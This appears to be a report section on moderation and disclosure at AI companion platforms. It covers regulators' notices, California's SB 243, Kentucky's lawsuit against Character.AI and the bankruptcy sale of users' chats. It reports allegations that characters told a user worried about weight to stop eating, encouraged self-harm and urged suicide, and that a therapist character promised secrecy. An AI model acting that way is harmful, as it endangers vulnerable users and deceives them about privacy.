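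Identity checks make it harder for banned creators to return, but they would do less to stop first offenders, who were the great majority of rule-breakers in OpenAI's GPT Store. Harmless creators may also not want to give a company their ID, for example if they based a character like Theo, the supportive older brother, on their own recovery. A platform could require ID only from creators who want their characters recommended, and let everyone else publish to a smaller audience.

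Roblox's fee would work poorly for AI characters. At $10 per character, a creator with 17 characters, the average Kieserman and colleagues found, would pay $170. Most creators are probably hobbyists, and many would stop publishing. One refundable deposit per account would be fairer.

Gradual access is the most useful of these ideas, but the audience should not be divided by age. *Beyond Age-Based Restrictions* (Panchanadikar, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,000 Roblox reviews by parents and children, argues that fixed age limits are too crude even for children. An adult with an eating disorder may be in more danger from Maren than a healthy 15-year-old, so limiting a trial to adults would not make the character safe.

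A platform should therefore test a character before any trial, then limit how many people can chat with it until moderators have enough evidence. That evidence should come from separate users and blocked replies rather than time spent.

### Where the comparison fails

Players can behave unpredictably, but a game's script stays the same until its creator changes it, and Roblox checks each update. A character's replies can change even when nobody has edited its record. If a platform replaces its model, every label that it based on test conversations is out of date, and it should first retest the characters that deal with illness or have the most users.

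Other players can also usually see what happens in a game. If players on Harbour Bench encourage someone to hurt himself, another player can object or report them, but nobody else sees a user's private chat with Maren.

The comparison works better for monitoring conversations. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that Roblox's filters missed harm that built up over several messages, and that a few persistent users wrote most of the harmful content. On a companion platform, though, the persistent source of harm may be the company's own model, which the company cannot ban as it would a user.

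Roblox faces this problem too, because some of its games now include AI characters. Its questionnaire separates limited interactions with AI from extended ones, where the AI remembers earlier sessions or the game is mainly an open-ended chat with an AI character. Bram would count as extended. This distinction identifies the games most like companion apps, but creators do not have to say what the character talks about. Neither answer appears in the published criteria for the four labels.

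## What platforms disclose, voluntarily and under compulsion

Character platforms hold the evidence of how well they moderate, including the characters' hidden definitions, the chats and the platforms' own moderation decisions. Much of what the public knows about this evidence comes from one regulator's questions and from court cases. Neither source has revealed how many people chatted with characters that promote self-harm or disordered eating before a company acted.

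### What transparency reports count

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online services to publish a moderation report at least once a year. A company must count the notices it received about illegal content, the restrictions it imposed on its own initiative and the complaints about its decisions. It must also disclose how long it typically took to act on a notice, how many decisions it reversed after a complaint and how accurate its automatic tools are.

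Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. Nomi, with seven employees, may therefore not have to publish anything. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety alone in September 2025, so it was probably too large to be exempt. The duty applies to content that users store on a service, which should include character records, but it is unclear how far the Act applies to chats.

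A company can meet disclosure requirements without revealing much about eating disorder content. In the EU database where online platforms file the reasons for their moderation decisions, promoting eating disorders is only an optional label within the self-harm category. Totals, such as Roblox's 34 measures against self-harm, are also hard to interpret.

TikTok's reports are more useful. They separate suicide and self-harm from disordered eating and body image. For each category, TikTok publishes the share of removed videos that it took down within 24 hours and the share it took down before anyone watched them. The second figure comes close to measuring exposure, but it leaves out every harmful video that TikTok never found.

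Around 2021, Meta sampled what people viewed on Facebook and Instagram and estimated that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-injury made up at most about 0.05% of views. Those rules also cover eating disorders, but the estimate does not separate them.

A character platform could copy both methods, but it would need to count harmful chats as well as harmful characters, because a character's replies differ from user to user.

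### What eSafety could compel

The four companies answered eSafety because the Australian regulator sent them legal notices on 16 October 2025. It asked how each company was meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which set out the reasonable steps the Australian government expects online services to take. All four had to describe the same period, July to September 2025, so their answers are easier to compare than reports that companies design themselves.

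eSafety chose Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi because they were among the most popular companion services with Australian children. It stressed that a notice did not mean it was more concerned about these companies than about others. JanitorAI, PolyBuzz and Talkie were not among the four, so the findings say nothing about them.

The questions brought out details that an outsider could hardly discover, such as which models had no filters. They also revealed that Character.AI, Chai and Nomi trained later models on users' conversations. All three said they used classifiers to detect self-harm in this material. If those classifiers miss conversations in which a character praises fasting, the next model may learn to do the same. Chub AI did not train on conversations, but it retrained 56% of its models on other data without checking that data for self-harm.

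All four companies also did some red-teaming, or trying to make their models produce harmful replies. Character.AI and Chai said they tested every model in use, while Chub AI and Nomi tested only some. Nomi said it held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI made no changes in response to its tests during the three months.

eSafety, which did not test the answers, expects companies to respond truthfully. It published only a summary, leaving out some details for public safety, so a company that exaggerated would have been hard to catch from the published findings.

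The choice of questions is a bigger problem for comparing the companies, because eSafety asked which models had filters, not how well the filters worked. A company with a poor classifier on every model would look better than one with an excellent classifier only on the model that handles nearly all its chats.

Character.AI said it could not supply error rates because it monitors its tools in other ways, including "prevalence testing". It has apparently tried to measure how common harmful material is on its platform, which outside researchers have been unable to do. eSafety's published findings do not include the result. A future notice could ask for it, which may be more useful than asking for error rates.

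### What changed after the notices

eSafety lists changes that the companies had made or intended to make, without always distinguishing between the two:

| Company | Changes reported to eSafety |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users, no open-ended chat for under-18s, work on sentiment analysis |
| Chai | No free access in Australia, redirection of some harmful messages, a better system for user reports |
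| Nomi | Age checks, better detection of self-harm material, a hidden instruction against encouraging self-harm |
| Chub AI | Withdrawal from Australia |

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent its notice, so the timing doesn't support crediting the notice with the withdrawal. eSafety links the withdrawal to its discussions with companies about protecting children, so earlier contact may have prompted it. Chub AI did not have to improve anything for its users in other countries.

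On 29 October, 13 days after the notice, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The change was not limited to Australia, and the company was also facing lawsuits in the United States, so the notice was probably not the main reason. Nomi's new instruction more likely resulted from the notices, because the company added it after the reporting period and it dealt with a weakness that the questions had exposed.

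Several answers were already out of date when eSafety published them in 2026. A single notice covers only one quarter, so eSafety would have to ask the same questions again to find out whether a company is improving.

### Reports due from 2027

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data online. Each company must report how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping its chatbots from producing replies about suicide.

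The number of referrals will be easy to misread. It will be high if a company shows a crisis message whenever a story includes a funeral, and low if the company misses most real crises. One person may also account for many referrals. The number does not show whether users needed help, whether they contacted the service or what the character wrote next.

The law does not require companies to report how many harmful characters they found or how many people had used them. It also does not mention eating disorders, so a company could report everything the law requires and reveal nothing about characters like Maren, the running coach.

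The first reports should cover 2026. If the sale of Character.AI closes at the end of December, the new owner may have to report on a year when it did not run the platform.

SB 243 also lets people sue a company that injures them by breaking the law. Their lawyers could then demand internal records that the annual report leaves out, such as those showing how a filter handled a particular conversation.

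### What Kentucky alleges

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of releasing a dangerous product that encourages suicide and self-injury, and of putting growth ahead of children's safety. The state still has to prove these allegations.

Kentucky's argument about what the founders knew starts with their work at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. The state alleges that Google's executives decided not to release LaMDA because of unresolved concerns about safety and moderation, and that the founders left to build something similar. It quotes Shazeer telling an interviewer in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky also claims that the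 founders launched Character.AI in September 2022 before finishing the necessary safety work.

Shazeer's public remarks support the claim that the founders knew such a model could behave unpredictably and still wanted to move fast, but those remarks do not show that anyone at the company knowingly left a particular character online that promoted self-harm.

The passages that Kentucky made public in October 2026 come closer to that. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several conversations from 2025. In one, a character allegedly insulted a user worried about their weight and told them to stop eating. In another, a character allegedly encouraged a user considering self-harm. Kentucky says some of the users were children but does not give the ages of the users in these examples.

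In March 2025, a user allegedly emailed Character.AI's help centre to complain about a character's hostile replies, one of which urged suicide. If that is true, the company received a direct warning. To judge its response, a court would need to know whether anyone read the email or examined the character's record, and how many other people were chatting with the character. It would also matter whether the creator had written the hostility into the character or the model had produced it unprompted.

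Kentucky and Character.AI have also given conflicting accounts of the platform's safeguards. The state alleges that Character.AI lacks parental controls and adequate filters, and that children can get past its age restriction with a false birthdate. Character.AI told eSafety that its service for under-18s had parental controls in the summer of 2025, and that it filtered self-harm content on all relevant models. They may partly disagree about what counts as adequate. To settle the dispute, a court can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which goes further than eSafety's notices did.

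Character.AI's public statements have emphasised what it has changed. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2026 the company announced better access to mental health resources for users who express thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and stronger oversight of conversations. Those measures do not address Kentucky's specific allegations about 2025. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't, but one person's attempt after the company had changed its safeguards is weak evidence either way.

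Families had sued before the state did. In the best-known case, a mother sued over the 2024 suicide of her 14-year-old son. In early 2026, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits about self-harm and suicide among teenagers, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A settlement can spare a family a painful trial, but then no court decides whether the allegations are true, and internal documents that would have come out at trial may stay private.

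### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while it defended itself against lawsuits and investigations. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue to enforce its consumer protection laws, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect any money.

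The sale then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October | 40 attorneys general publicise their request that the court protect children and consumers in any sale |
| 4 November | The court approves rules for the bidding |
| 14 November | Character.AI picks Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as opening bidder for the platform |
| 23 November | 42 attorneys general object to the terms |
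| 1 December | Smirks and Pangs wins the auction |
| 7 and 8 December | Court hearing on the sale |
| Around 31 December | Expected completion |

The first request appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises the later objection from 41 states and the District of Columbia. The states were worried about users' chat histories, which included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of these conversations were with characters posing as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one therapist character that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you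 and me."

Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address. Character.AI also gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and the sale included those scores. The states do not explain what the scores measure. A platform has good reason to track users who seem to be in danger, because it may need to respond more carefully the next time they write. But a score based on conversations about suicide or not eating could reveal a person's illness to anyone who obtains it.

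The states mainly objected that the buyer could do almost anything with this data. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete chats when users asked, and it could pass the data on to another owner. The states also said that Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble but had not given the same information to the court, the states or users.

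Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's backer confidential because it was commercially sensitive. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company disclose the name. Dupré reports that the backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs opened with $10 million in cash and won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. According to Faisal, the licence covers code for training and safety but no user data or finished models.

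After the auction, Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* says that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will keep the platform running, and that chat histories are moving with it so users can continue their conversations. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards.

Leaving under-18s' accounts out of the sale meets one of the states' demands, but apparently not all of them. The states wanted to protect any chat that a user wrote as a minor. As the company describes it, the exclusion would not cover someone who confided in a character at 15 and is now 19, because that account now belongs to an adult. It also would not cover what adults have written about suicide or eating disorders.

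The court had not ruled on the sale as of 6 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it is clear how Character.AI built those models and whether it had the right to use the data.

A new owner also needs the records of removed characters and banned creators for moderation, or it may not recognise Maren when somebody uploads her again. Those records need not include what her users wrote, so the court could let the new owner have them while restricting access to the most sensitive chats.

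### Why a count of removals misleads

None of these disclosures shows whether moderation reduced harm, and neither does the number of characters companies removed, which is the figure they can most easily publish.

The number of characters a platform removes doesn't show how much people used them. Suppose a platform hosts 51 characters that promote disordered eating. Fifty have had 10 chats each, and the other has had 100,000. If moderators remove only the 50, the platform can report 50 removals even though 99.5% of the chats were with the character that is still online. If they remove only the popular one, the platform reports a single removal and looks less active, although it has dealt with nearly all the exposure.

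The comparison depends on how often each character's chats contain harmful replies. If every chat with the 50 small characters contained one, they would account for 500 harmful chats. The popular character would match that total if 0.5% of its chats contained a harmful reply. A blatant coach would easily exceed that rate, but an ordinary boyfriend character that occasionally supports skipping meals might not.

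Timing matters just as much. If the popular character gained 1,000 chats a day, moderators would report one removal whether they removed it after one day and 1,000 chats or after 100 days and 100,000 chats.

A median can also make the problem look small. If the platform eventually removed all 51 characters, the median number of chats before removal would be 10, but the mean would be about 1,970. A report should therefore give the total number of chats and the highest count for a single character along with the median.

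### Five figures worth publishing

A platform could give a much clearer picture with five figures, each calculated separately for self-harm and suicide and for eating disorders:

| Figure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of characters, and of chats, that break the rule, from random samples |
| Exposure before removal | How many people chatted with each removed character, and for how long |
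| Time to action | The time from publication, and from the first report, until the character stops replying |
| Reversals on appeal | Reversed removals as a share of appeals and of all removals |
| Returns after removal | The share of removed characters that came back as copies, and how many people used the copies |

Prevalence is the most important measure because it includes harm that moderators have not found. A large company can also afford to measure it. If one chat in 1,000 breaks the rule, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 10 such chats, and the platform could conclude that the true share is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. Reading the sample would cost about $12,500, based on Rodriguez and colleagues' estimate for a five-minute human review. That is a lot for a company of Nomi's size, which could use a smaller sample and report a less precise figure.

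To limit the loss of privacy, a platform can first remove names and account details and have a classifier hide passages unrelated to the rule. It should also tell users it does this. The published figure would contain no personal information, unlike the chats and risk scores in the Character.AI sale.

To show exposure, the platform should report how many people used the character and for how long, rather than how many messages they sent. Ten people who each talked to Maren every day for two months may be in more danger than 100 who closed the chat after her greeting.

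Platforms need to measure time to action from both a character's publication and the first report about it. If a character like Maren had been online for five months before anyone reported her, removing her two hours after that report would look fast only by the second measure. The measurement should end only when she can no longer reply to anybody. If it ended when she disappeared from search, a platform could improve its figure while her existing users carried on chatting.

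Reversals help show how often moderators wrongly remove characters like Theo, the supportive older brother. If a platform removes 1,000 characters, creators appeal 100 of those removals and the platform reverses 30, the reversal rate is 30% of appeals but only 3% of removals. The true error rate could be higher than 3% because many creators never appeal. The platform should therefore also have a second reviewer check a random sample of unappealed removals.

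The number of removed characters that return as copies is the easiest figure to make look good, because a platform that never searches for copies will find none. The company would therefore have to publish how it searches for them. A rise might mean that detection has improved, if the company had just introduced a better matching tool.

A company could also manipulate the other figures. For example, it could reduce its reported prevalence by counting only "severe" eating disorders. Companies should therefore publish the definition their reviewers used and recalculate earlier figures when it changes. An outside auditor could then draw its own random sample and label it without seeing the company's labels. eSafety's notices show that a regulator can make companies answer the same questions, and such an audit would show whether their answers are accurate.
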